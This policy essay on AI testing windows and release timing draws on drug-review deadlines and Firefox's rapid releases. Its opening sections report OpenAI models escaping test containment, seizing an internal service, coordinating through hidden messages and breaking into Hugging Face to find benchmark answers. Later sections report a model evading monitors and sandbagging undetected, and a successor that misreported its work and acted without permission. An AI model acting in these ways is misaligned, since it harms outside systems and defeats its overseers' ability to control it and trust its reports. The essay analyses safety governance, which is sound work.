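In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models were looking for the benchmark's answers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training get past a block on internet access, and an internal team notices |
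| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to an ExploitGym run; they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
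| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. By 5 July it knew that models under evaluation had taken over one of its services. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. But its incident response leaders hadn't yet realised that the agents were leaving messages for one another, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI already had the important evidence but misjudged it, so more days of testing wouldn't have helped.

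GPT-5.6 went on sale while this was happening. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. It isn't clear whether the people who approved the launch knew that agents had taken over an internal service four days earlier. If they did, they had a good reason to wait until staff had worked out which models were responsible.

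OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attackers carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The same OpenAI models also got into accounts on four other services, using passwords or keys left exposed on the internet.

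Testing a model's dangerous abilities is risky because measuring the most it can do requires weakening its safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its classifiers for this reason. After retesting, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, GPT-5.6 was safer in public use than in OpenAI's own tests. A model this good at hacking can do harm during testing unless the test environment can contain it, but arguments for longer testing before release usually assume that a model can do no harm at that stage.

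This changes the square-root model of the release date, in which each day of delay costs c and releasing after t days of testing carries an expected harm of A/t. If each day of testing also carries an expected harm of r, the best testing time falls from √(A/c) to √(A/(c + r)). With the earlier invented figures of A = 3,600 and c = 1, the best testing time falls from 60 days to 30 if r = 3. If better isolation lowers r to 0.25, it rises to about 54 days. Spending on a secure test environment can therefore make longer testing worthwhile.

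Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of what worried them. However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident, notes that the bill requires companies to report serious events only when they happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. It would apparently exempt an attack that began in a test, however much damage the attack did. The bill was drafted before the breach was disclosed, which may explain the gap.

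The breach also used up time that OpenAI could have spent on testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It gave safety work priority in the move to more secure systems, but many workloads were still waiting a month after the breach.

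OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have prevented the breach, because on 27 June staff let a run continue after linking it to suspicious activity. Monitored work needs roughly 20% more computing power, so a research team under full monitoring can do about a sixth less with the same chips.

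### Astra's 27 days

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was not involved in the breach. On 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

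OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on Astra that didn't satisfy stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had met either condition. It also began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent. Confirming the rating took another 25 days. A few days of testing can evidently be enough to justify stopping work, though a release would require far more.

OpenAI needed new tests to confirm the rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included some of the software flaws used in the benchmark. OpenAI built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system into working attacks.

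That summer's two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face breach and affected some of Astra's training. Separately, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so some of the delay affected models that customers hadn't heard of yet.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. These safeguards included stronger refusals and monitors that can stop an agent partway through a task. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

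OpenAI launched Astra despite a worrying test result. When told to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Some of the monitoring OpenAI added for the launch relies on the model's chain of thought, and Astra had become better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

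*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the launch, welcomes the wider monitoring but rejects OpenAI's broad claims about alignment because they rest on counts of bad behaviour in everyday tasks. This objection is strong, since a model that can hide its abilities in one test might hide bad intentions in another. OpenAI itself wants ways of checking alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Researchers would probably need much longer than 27 days to develop them, so a somewhat longer delay wouldn't have shown whether the model was aligned.

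The delay also didn't give every outside tester more time. Apollo Research had only three days with a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI seems to have spent most of the 27 days strengthening safeguards and confirming the cyber rating, which was sensible given what it had found. Delaying a model for safety doesn't necessarily give independent evaluators more time to test it.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards but gives no figure. The effect on its releases is hard to see. Astra came out 28 days after the previous dated release, which had also followed a 28-day interval, and OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date that outsiders could compare with the actual one. Constellation Research thought the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), but OpenAI could still present Astra at launch as the world's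 most intelligent model.

Fear of losing ground had already led Anthropic to weaken a similar commitment. Axios reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. OpenAI's delay suggests that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its lead, but this one case can't refute Anthropic's argument, because OpenAI might have lost its lead during a longer pause.

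The US government doesn't seem to have ordered the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. Officials had briefed some companies that week on a framework for evaluating models before release, but the companies still didn't know how long a government review would take.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after launching Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October in ChatGPT and Codex. Zeff (2026) reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The cancelled model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

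Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

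A regression is relatively easy to act on. OpenAI already had a more honest AI agent, so it didn't have to decide how honest an agent must be before being sold. It also had recent results for comparison. On 22 September, less than a week before the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) reported in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests and measured Astra on the new versions.

The choice of tests mattered more here than their length. If OpenAI had relied on the checks it used for the GPT-4o update in April 2025, GPT-6.1 Astra might well have passed, since it was more capable and many users would probably have liked it. After that episode, OpenAI promised that deception could block a launch. The Hugging Face breach then gave the company a strong reason to test whether models stay within their instructions. Tests for deception and for staying within instructions both contributed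 to the cancellation.

OpenAI doesn't treat every regression this way. In August it released the GPT-5.6 Sol update even though the update had done worse in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had some evidence from real users that the problem was less serious than the simulations suggested, but may have had none for GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the original report didn't name the two evaluations in which the model did worse. Without the evaluations' names and scores, outsiders can't tell how large a regression OpenAI would accept.

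Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than delaying Astra itself would have. Astra was already on sale, and Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before. But OpenAI lost a product to show at its annual developer conference, which began the day after the news broke. That day it added dots, its always-on agents, to Astra's system card instead. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

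Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which had done well in tests of whether it stayed within its permissions. It was clearly a better choice than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI was relying heavily on those results applying to agents that run continuously.

After a company cancels a release, the model remains on its computers. Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed inside the company or went to users. According to Kanchwala, OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

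### Other reasons to hold a model back

A sceptic could explain some of these decisions without mentioning safety. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of chips can't serve everybody who wants it. Citing safety sounds much better than admitting to a shortage. A well-publicised restriction also suggests that the company has the most powerful technology in the industry and handles it responsibly, which would appeal to investors if the company is preparing to sell shares.

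The sceptical reading fits Mythos Preview best. Limiting access to selected users would have saved computing power whatever the reason for the limit, and the two months before the June release may have given Anthropic time to add capacity as well as safeguards. For Astra, publicity is the more plausible motive, because a warning that a model might be dangerously good at hacking can also promote it as powerful. Four weeks after the warning, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

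Still, marketing doesn't easily explain everything OpenAI did. It paused its own training for two weeks and used a fifth more computing power on monitored work, neither of which was necessary to announce that its model was dangerous. Hugging Face also discovered the July attack itself and announced it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved, so OpenAI didn't invent its models' hacking ability to impress investors.

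The sceptical reading fits GPT-6.1 Astra least well. OpenAI sells agents to businesses that have to trust them with files, accounts and money, so announcing that the newest one misled users and acted without permission is poor advertising for the whole range. If chips had been short, OpenAI could have launched it slowly, charged more for it, or postponed it without mentioning deception.

Motives can also be mixed, and a restriction may be wise even if it suits the company. It is more useful to look at what would end the restriction than at why the company imposed it. If a company is short of chips, it should widen access when new data centres open. If it is worried about safety, it should say in advance which safeguards or test results would allow a wider release, and then publish them. OpenAI came fairly close to this with Astra. It named the threshold in August and described the new safeguards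 in September, but it decided for itself whether they were sufficient.

### Models that may stay inside the company

By November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that any safeguards would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models far more powerful than anything either company had on sale. They said the most advanced systems had become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to control even during internal tests, and that researchers had no reliable technical solution. Faisal (2026) summarises the article in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether...*.

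Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced that it would stop.

The sources are anonymous, employees may disagree about what counts as losing control of a model, and some may hope to influence debate inside their companies. But there are enough sources that Mills is unlikely to have been reporting one team's grievance, and OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach makes the claim more believable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) also mentions breaches at Anthropic and Meta, so the problem extends beyond one company's test environment.

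Keeping a model internal would prevent criminals from using it, unless they stole it. It would do much less to stop a model from acting without permission, since employees would still give it code to run and systems to work on. The research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was never going to be a product. Anthropic also said in its response to Mills that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company.

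An internal model may also get less outside scrutiny, because companies usually invite external evaluators shortly before a launch. Without a launch date, they have no obvious time to do so.

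## Deadlines and short release cycles in medicine and software

A launch date gives a company a reason to invite outside evaluators, but it also sets a deadline for their work. Nobody has measured how such deadlines affect AI safety by testing similar models for different lengths of time. Researchers have come closer to that experiment in medicine and software by studying two schedule changes. In 1992 the US Congress set time limits for reviewing new drugs, and in 2011 Mozilla switched its Firefox browser from roughly yearly releases to one every six weeks.

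### Drug reviews against a clock

Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding deadline for deciding whether companies could sell a new drug. Patients' groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to finish 90% of reviews on time. It had 6 months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments or treat diseases that have none, and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 months in 1997.

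*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why the FDA took these review deadlines seriously. The agency could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its goals. But once a review had passed its deadline, finishing it quickly no longer helped the agency meet that year's goal.

One study examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the Act, approvals did not peak at six months. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 until 1997 and in month 10 afterwards. Because the peak moved when Congress moved the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

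Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already studied what happened to these drugs after approval in a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Their main finding, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, was that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The 2012 paper covers a longer period. Among 337 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, it compares those approved in the last two months before their deadline with those approved at any other time. The ranges in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

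| After approval | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

A black-box warning is the most serious kind on an American drug label. An odds ratio of 3.3 means that if 5% of the other drugs later received one, about 15% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would. Those drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts as the others. The ranges are wide because few of the 337 drugs were withdrawn. A similar study of AI releases would have only about a dozen disclosed testing windows to work with.

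A deadline can matter even after ten months of review because some important work comes at the end. The FDA settles the label then, which tells doctors how to use the drug safely and who shouldn't take it. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish labels and of having too little time to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines went to an advisory committee less often than earlier drugs had. The evidence of this is weaker for drugs approved right at the deadline.

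If this is the mechanism, the total length of a review matters less than how much work is left for the last few weeks. A standard drug approved in month ten had a longer review than one approved in month seven. AI developers also leave important steps until late, such as fixing safeguards and checking the fixes. Faults like the configuration problem that stopped UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards are hard to correct before a fixed date.

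### The FDA's objections

FDA officials challenged the 2008 results, and the dispute continued after the 2012 paper. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 paper's data contain several clear errors and that its analysis leaves out obvious confounders (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After cleaning the data and including plausible confounders, they found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

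The most obvious confounder is difficulty. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and need all the available time for one with worrying trial results. The second drug would then be approved later and be more dangerous, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to control for this by matching drugs that were alike in other respects, but they concede that hidden differences could remain. On the other hand, their comparison group includes drugs that missed the deadline, and some of those were presumably the hardest to review.

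In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, FDA researchers Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question with different data and concluded that reviewers couldn't have foreseen later safety problems from the information they had. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the sample was more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received new boxed warnings. How close an approval came to its goal date did not predict either outcome.

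Those are small numbers. If half the drugs were approved near the deadline and the problems split evenly between the two halves, the 95% range for the odds ratio would run from about 0.3 to 3.4 for withdrawals and from 0.5 to 2.2 for warnings. That would be evidence against effects as large as those in the 2012 paper, but the study could easily have missed a doubling of the risk. The study also left out drugs submitted in the Act's first five years. The FDA may have learned to handle deadlines better after that, a possibility that Carpenter and colleagues raise.

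*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of the difficulty problem by studying deadlines that no law imposes. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They jumped in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in East Asia before Lunar New Year.

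How hard a drug is to review doesn't depend on whether Thanksgiving is near, yet drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death. The effect was larger in Decembers when regulators were especially busy. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December's drugs were more novel or that companies timed their applications to get a lax review. The study's weak point is its outcome measure, since more widely used drugs collect more reports. Still, the findings make it fairly likely that rushing the end of a review does some harm, even if the true effect is much smaller than a sevenfold rise in withdrawals.

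### What slower approval costs

Deadlines also got drugs to patients sooner. According to KFF Health News, the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. Extra staff probably account for some of the difference. If a new drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, getting it to patients 14 months earlier saves nearly 1,200 lives.

Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Two such drugs a year would more than offset the low estimate, and eight would offset the high one. They can't observe how much good the drugs did, so they accept that rushing could help if regulators are normally too cautious. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, adds that slow and expensive approval leads companies to develop fewer drugs. Adverse event reports don't show the effect of drugs that were never developed.

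It isn't clear whether the Act made new drugs more dangerous overall. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings before and after it. But PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes a study led by the physician Cassie Frank that found a higher rate after the Act than the 21.2% before it. The rates are hard to compare because older drugs have had more years to receive warnings. Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, report that faster reviews of high-risk heart devices are associated with a greater likelihood of adverse-event reports, but this is also only a correlation.

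A regulator can be too slow in general and still rush the wrong cases. Cohen and colleagues point out that even if drug reviews are too strict, it makes no sense to relax them only for drugs that happen to come up in December. Likewise, an AI developer that tests too much should cut back on its low-risk models, not on whichever model is due when a rival launches. Reviews may also be able to go faster without lowering standards. *An FDA Report Card*, by DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok, examines nearly 200 drugs and finds that performance varies widely among the FDA's review divisions. The diseases they deal with probably explain some of that variation, but perhaps not all.

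### Firefox every six weeks

Mozilla switched Firefox to faster releases in 2011, partly to compete with Google's Chrome, which was taking its users. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues used the switch as a natural experiment, because the product and most of the people working on it stayed the same. They compared versions 3.6 and 4, from the old schedule, with versions 5 to 9, from the new one.

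After release, users reported about as many bugs per day under both schedules, and the number of crashes per day was similar, but the new versions crashed sooner after people opened them. Khomh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from weaker testing or from a few unlucky bugs. The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, but engineers fixed a smaller share of the bugs that people reported during testing.

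Repair times may have fallen less than they appear to, because the 6-day figure includes only bugs that engineers had already fixed. Firefox 9 came out the day before the study period ended, so any slow repairs to the newest versions would have come too late to be counted. A bigger limitation for AI is that Khomh and colleagues counted only bugs linked to crashes. A flaw that lets a thief read someone's passwords may never crash the browser, so the study can't show whether fast releases let through more of the faults that most resemble jailbreaks.

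Testing also lasted longer than the six weeks between releases. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, with roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before it went to everyone else. A new feature therefore had 12 to 18 weeks of use before general release, depending on when engineers added it, while later versions moved through the earlier channels. A company can release often and still test each version for months if it can test several at once.

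Frequent releases can make deadlines less stressful. A feature that missed a release might wait a year for the next one under Mozilla's old schedule, but only six weeks under the new one, so engineers had less reason to push in unfinished work. Mozilla argued that "small, frequent releases improve quality". The FDA's reviewers could not postpone work in this way, because a review that missed its deadline counted as late.

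Mozilla struggled with the amount of feedback. By August 2011, about 2,600 bugs had gone untouched since Firefox 4's release five months earlier. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that Mozilla prioritized recently fixed problems in its fast releases, whereas it had worked through the backlog in its older, slower ones. They doubt that a faster schedule always gets finished fixes to users sooner. Developers can learn more from real use than from testing, but only if somebody has time to read the reports.

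### Surveys of software teams

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams for over a decade. It asks how often they deploy changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail and how quickly the team restores service afterwards. Its best-known result is that the strongest teams deploy much more often than others and also have fewer failed changes. If that holds generally, teams can release both quickly and safely.

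The surveys are weak evidence that releasing often makes changes less likely to fail. Skilled engineers with good automated tests can release often because their changes rarely fail, and a weaker team that copied only the schedule might do worse. Respondents also describe their own teams' performance. RedMonk (2025), a firm of software industry analysts, explains that DORA's categories, from low to elite, had different boundaries each year and were never meant as a scorecard. The share of changes that fail, which is the measure closest to safety, fitted worst with the other measures, and this led DORA to revise its method in 2024.

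*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses, concludes that AI tools amplify what is already there, helping well-run organisations and worsening the problems of badly run ones. Frequent releases may well have the same effect.

A low failure rate can also still mean many failures. A team that deploys 100 changes a month with a 5% failure rate averages five failures a month, while a team that makes one large release a month with a 20% failure rate averages one every five months. The first team is better off only if its failures are small and easy to undo.

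### Why drugs and browsers differ

The drug and software results fit together once the time a fault stays in use is taken into account. Suppose a fault does harm h per day, the maker takes D days to notice it, and a repair takes R days to reach users. The total harm is:

h × (D + R)

For Firefox, crash reports arrived automatically and the median repair took 6 days. Users then needed time to update. Firefox 7 accounted for half of all crash reports four weeks after its release, whereas Firefox 4 had taken nine weeks to reach that share. D + R was therefore roughly a month.

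With drugs, D alone can be years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. In the study that PNHP describes, half of all black-box warnings came after a drug had been on sale for 12 years. If two faults do the same harm each day, one that lasts 2.2 years does more than 20 times as much damage as one that lasts a month. The FDA can take a drug off the market, but it can't undo what the drug has already done to a patient. Finding a fault before release is therefore worth far more for a drug than for a browser.

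### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so R can be even shorter than for Firefox. OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update for everyone within about five days, and users didn't have to install anything. D depends on the kind of harm. If a model writes faulty code, users soon complain, and the release is much like a software update. If it encourages emotional dependence, the harm may take months to appear, as it does with many drugs. A few more weeks of testing would probably not reveal it, for the reason Schick and colleagues give about late drug reactions. The developer would do better to spend that effort monitoring for the harm after release.

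The formula fails when a single use can do severe harm. If a jailbroken model gives someone working instructions for a pathogen, the developer can block the jailbreak an hour later, but that person still has the instructions. An agent that breaks into another company's systems also does damage that an update can't reverse. A hosted model can therefore resemble a browser in its coding abilities and a drug in its advanced biology, and a developer could reasonably release the coding abilities after a short test while withholding the biology for much longer.

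Models with downloadable weights are closer to drugs, and in some ways harder to recall. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it and the remaining pills run out or expire, but copies of a model stay usable. Releasing a safer version doesn't help much either, because an attacker can keep using the old one. Even among Firefox users, who had good reason to update, almost 20% stayed on an outdated version for a very long time. Developers also can't see how people use a model on their own computers, so they may take much longer to notice harm. The argument for a long testing window is therefore strongest for these models.

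Such a testing window is also more useful for downloadable weights in one respect. The developer can't update the copies people already have, so the test results still apply to them, though users may retrain the model themselves. But the fact that a release can't be undone doesn't by itself justify a long delay. If a new model adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download, another month of testing would protect hardly anyone.

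## Rules and proposals for protecting testing time

The FDA's deadlines set a maximum time for drug reviews, whereas most proposals for AI testing set a minimum. A minimum helps testers because, if a developer can't launch for four weeks, testing during those weeks doesn't delay the launch.

The square-root model gives a rough idea of how much a minimum testing time could help. With its invented figures, a developer with a close rival and limited liability tested for 15 days, and society's total loss was 255. If a law made this developer test for 28 days, the loss would fall to about 157, nearly three quarters of the way to the lowest possible figure of 120. But the same law would waste time on a fairly harmless AI model. If A is 100 instead of 3,600, the best testing time is 10 days, with a total loss of 20, and a 28-day minimum raises the loss to about 32. Lawmakers would therefore have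 to separate dangerous AI models from harmless ones, which is harder than choosing a number of days.

### Twenty business days

The best-known minimum is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to Appendix 3.4, which miclchen quotes, testing for "at least 20 business days" is "appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same minimum as "often necessary" for a narrower group, "substantially novel systems".

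Twenty business days is four calendar weeks, longer than nearly every period for outside testing that companies have disclosed. However, the words "most" and "often" allow a company to argue that its own model needs less time.

Companies also choose whether to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they have good reason to sign, because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. Other companies have to prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

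The Code also requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, says a company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

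The "similarly safe" exemption makes sense for a developer that updates its models every few weeks. But similarity depends partly on benchmark scores. The sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, so an exemption like this could easily have covered it.

The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator may be easier to abuse. If regulators accepted a refusal like Apollo Research's over Claude Opus 4.6 as proof that no evaluator was available, a developer could avoid the duty by offering too little testing time for any careful evaluator to accept.

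A minimum testing period also doesn't guarantee that testers can use the time well. Twenty days of rate-limited access to a checkpoint that engineers are about to replace may be less useful than five days with the final model and its chain of thought. And if the company schedules its launch for day 21, the minimum becomes a deadline, with the same last-minute rush that worried critics of the FDA.

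The 20-day figure is based on experience. It is consistent with UK AISI's estimate that its three tiers of tests would take a month or longer, and with the view of Charnock and colleagues that evaluators often find only obvious weaknesses when they have three weeks or less. No experiment shows that 20 days is better than 15 or 30, but a rough standard gives evaluators a figure to cite when a developer offers them three days.

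### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A minimum testing period before launch does not restrict how a company uses a new model internally. Several proposals from 2026 would delay some internal use, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlines possible US legislation that would bar a company, for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

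*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For the next X days, the developer could use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, partly because newer models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents. In an emergency, the auditor could lift the restriction early for one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident.

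*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the longest wait. Companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. California's SB 27 would require a similar lag from April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill in December 2026 without specifying how long the lag would be.

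| Proposal | Wait | What the company can't do with the new model during the wait | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models | Other internal work, and public release if other rules permit |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days after training | The same | The same |
| annawang | 10 days after filing the hash, perhaps rising to 90 | Use it internally for anything except safety testing | Test it and continue training it |
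| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps 9 months after training | Use it for AI research | Work other than AI research |
| SB 27 | Not yet set | Use it to automate frontier AI research or improve training methods | Train it, test it, sell it and use it for safety work |

None of these waits stops the company from training the next model with older tools. In annawang's view, a ban on training the next checkpoint would backfire, because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up new ideas to use all at once when the wait ended.

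These waits are meant to give people time to find out what a model is like before it helps shape its successor. Lifland and colleagues add that a long wait postpones the time when an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or train the next model to share its aims. But OpenAI made about one release every 23 days in 2026, so a nine-month wait would leave its researchers working with a model about a dozen releases old.

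Critics mostly object that the shorter waits are too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI becomes uncontrollable after six more generations of Claude. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days.

Progress wouldn't stop during a waiting period, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use a forecasting model that accounts for this and estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three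 and a half to five months. Both articles rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

These figures measure how much a wait slows AI progress, but the wait may do more good by giving outsiders time to test. Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, and UK AISI had three to six working days with each of the last three Claude models for which its testing time was disclosed. Anthropic's 14 days could therefore double the time for outside testing while barely slowing AI progress. Outsiders would need access from the first day, however, and the published commitment doesn't promise that. It bars one use of the model during the wait but doesn't require anyone to test it. In this respect annawang's rule is better, because it reserves the days for testing and specifies the exact version testers should have.

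It is hard to check whether a company is complying with a wait. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could do the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors, so auditors would need to know how it uses nearly all of its computing power. SB 27 wouldn't require independent verification of companies' reports on their computing use until October 2028, 18 months after the lag begins. It would also exempt models below a certain amount of training computation, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies would use efficient small models for their research. They still support the bill, and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

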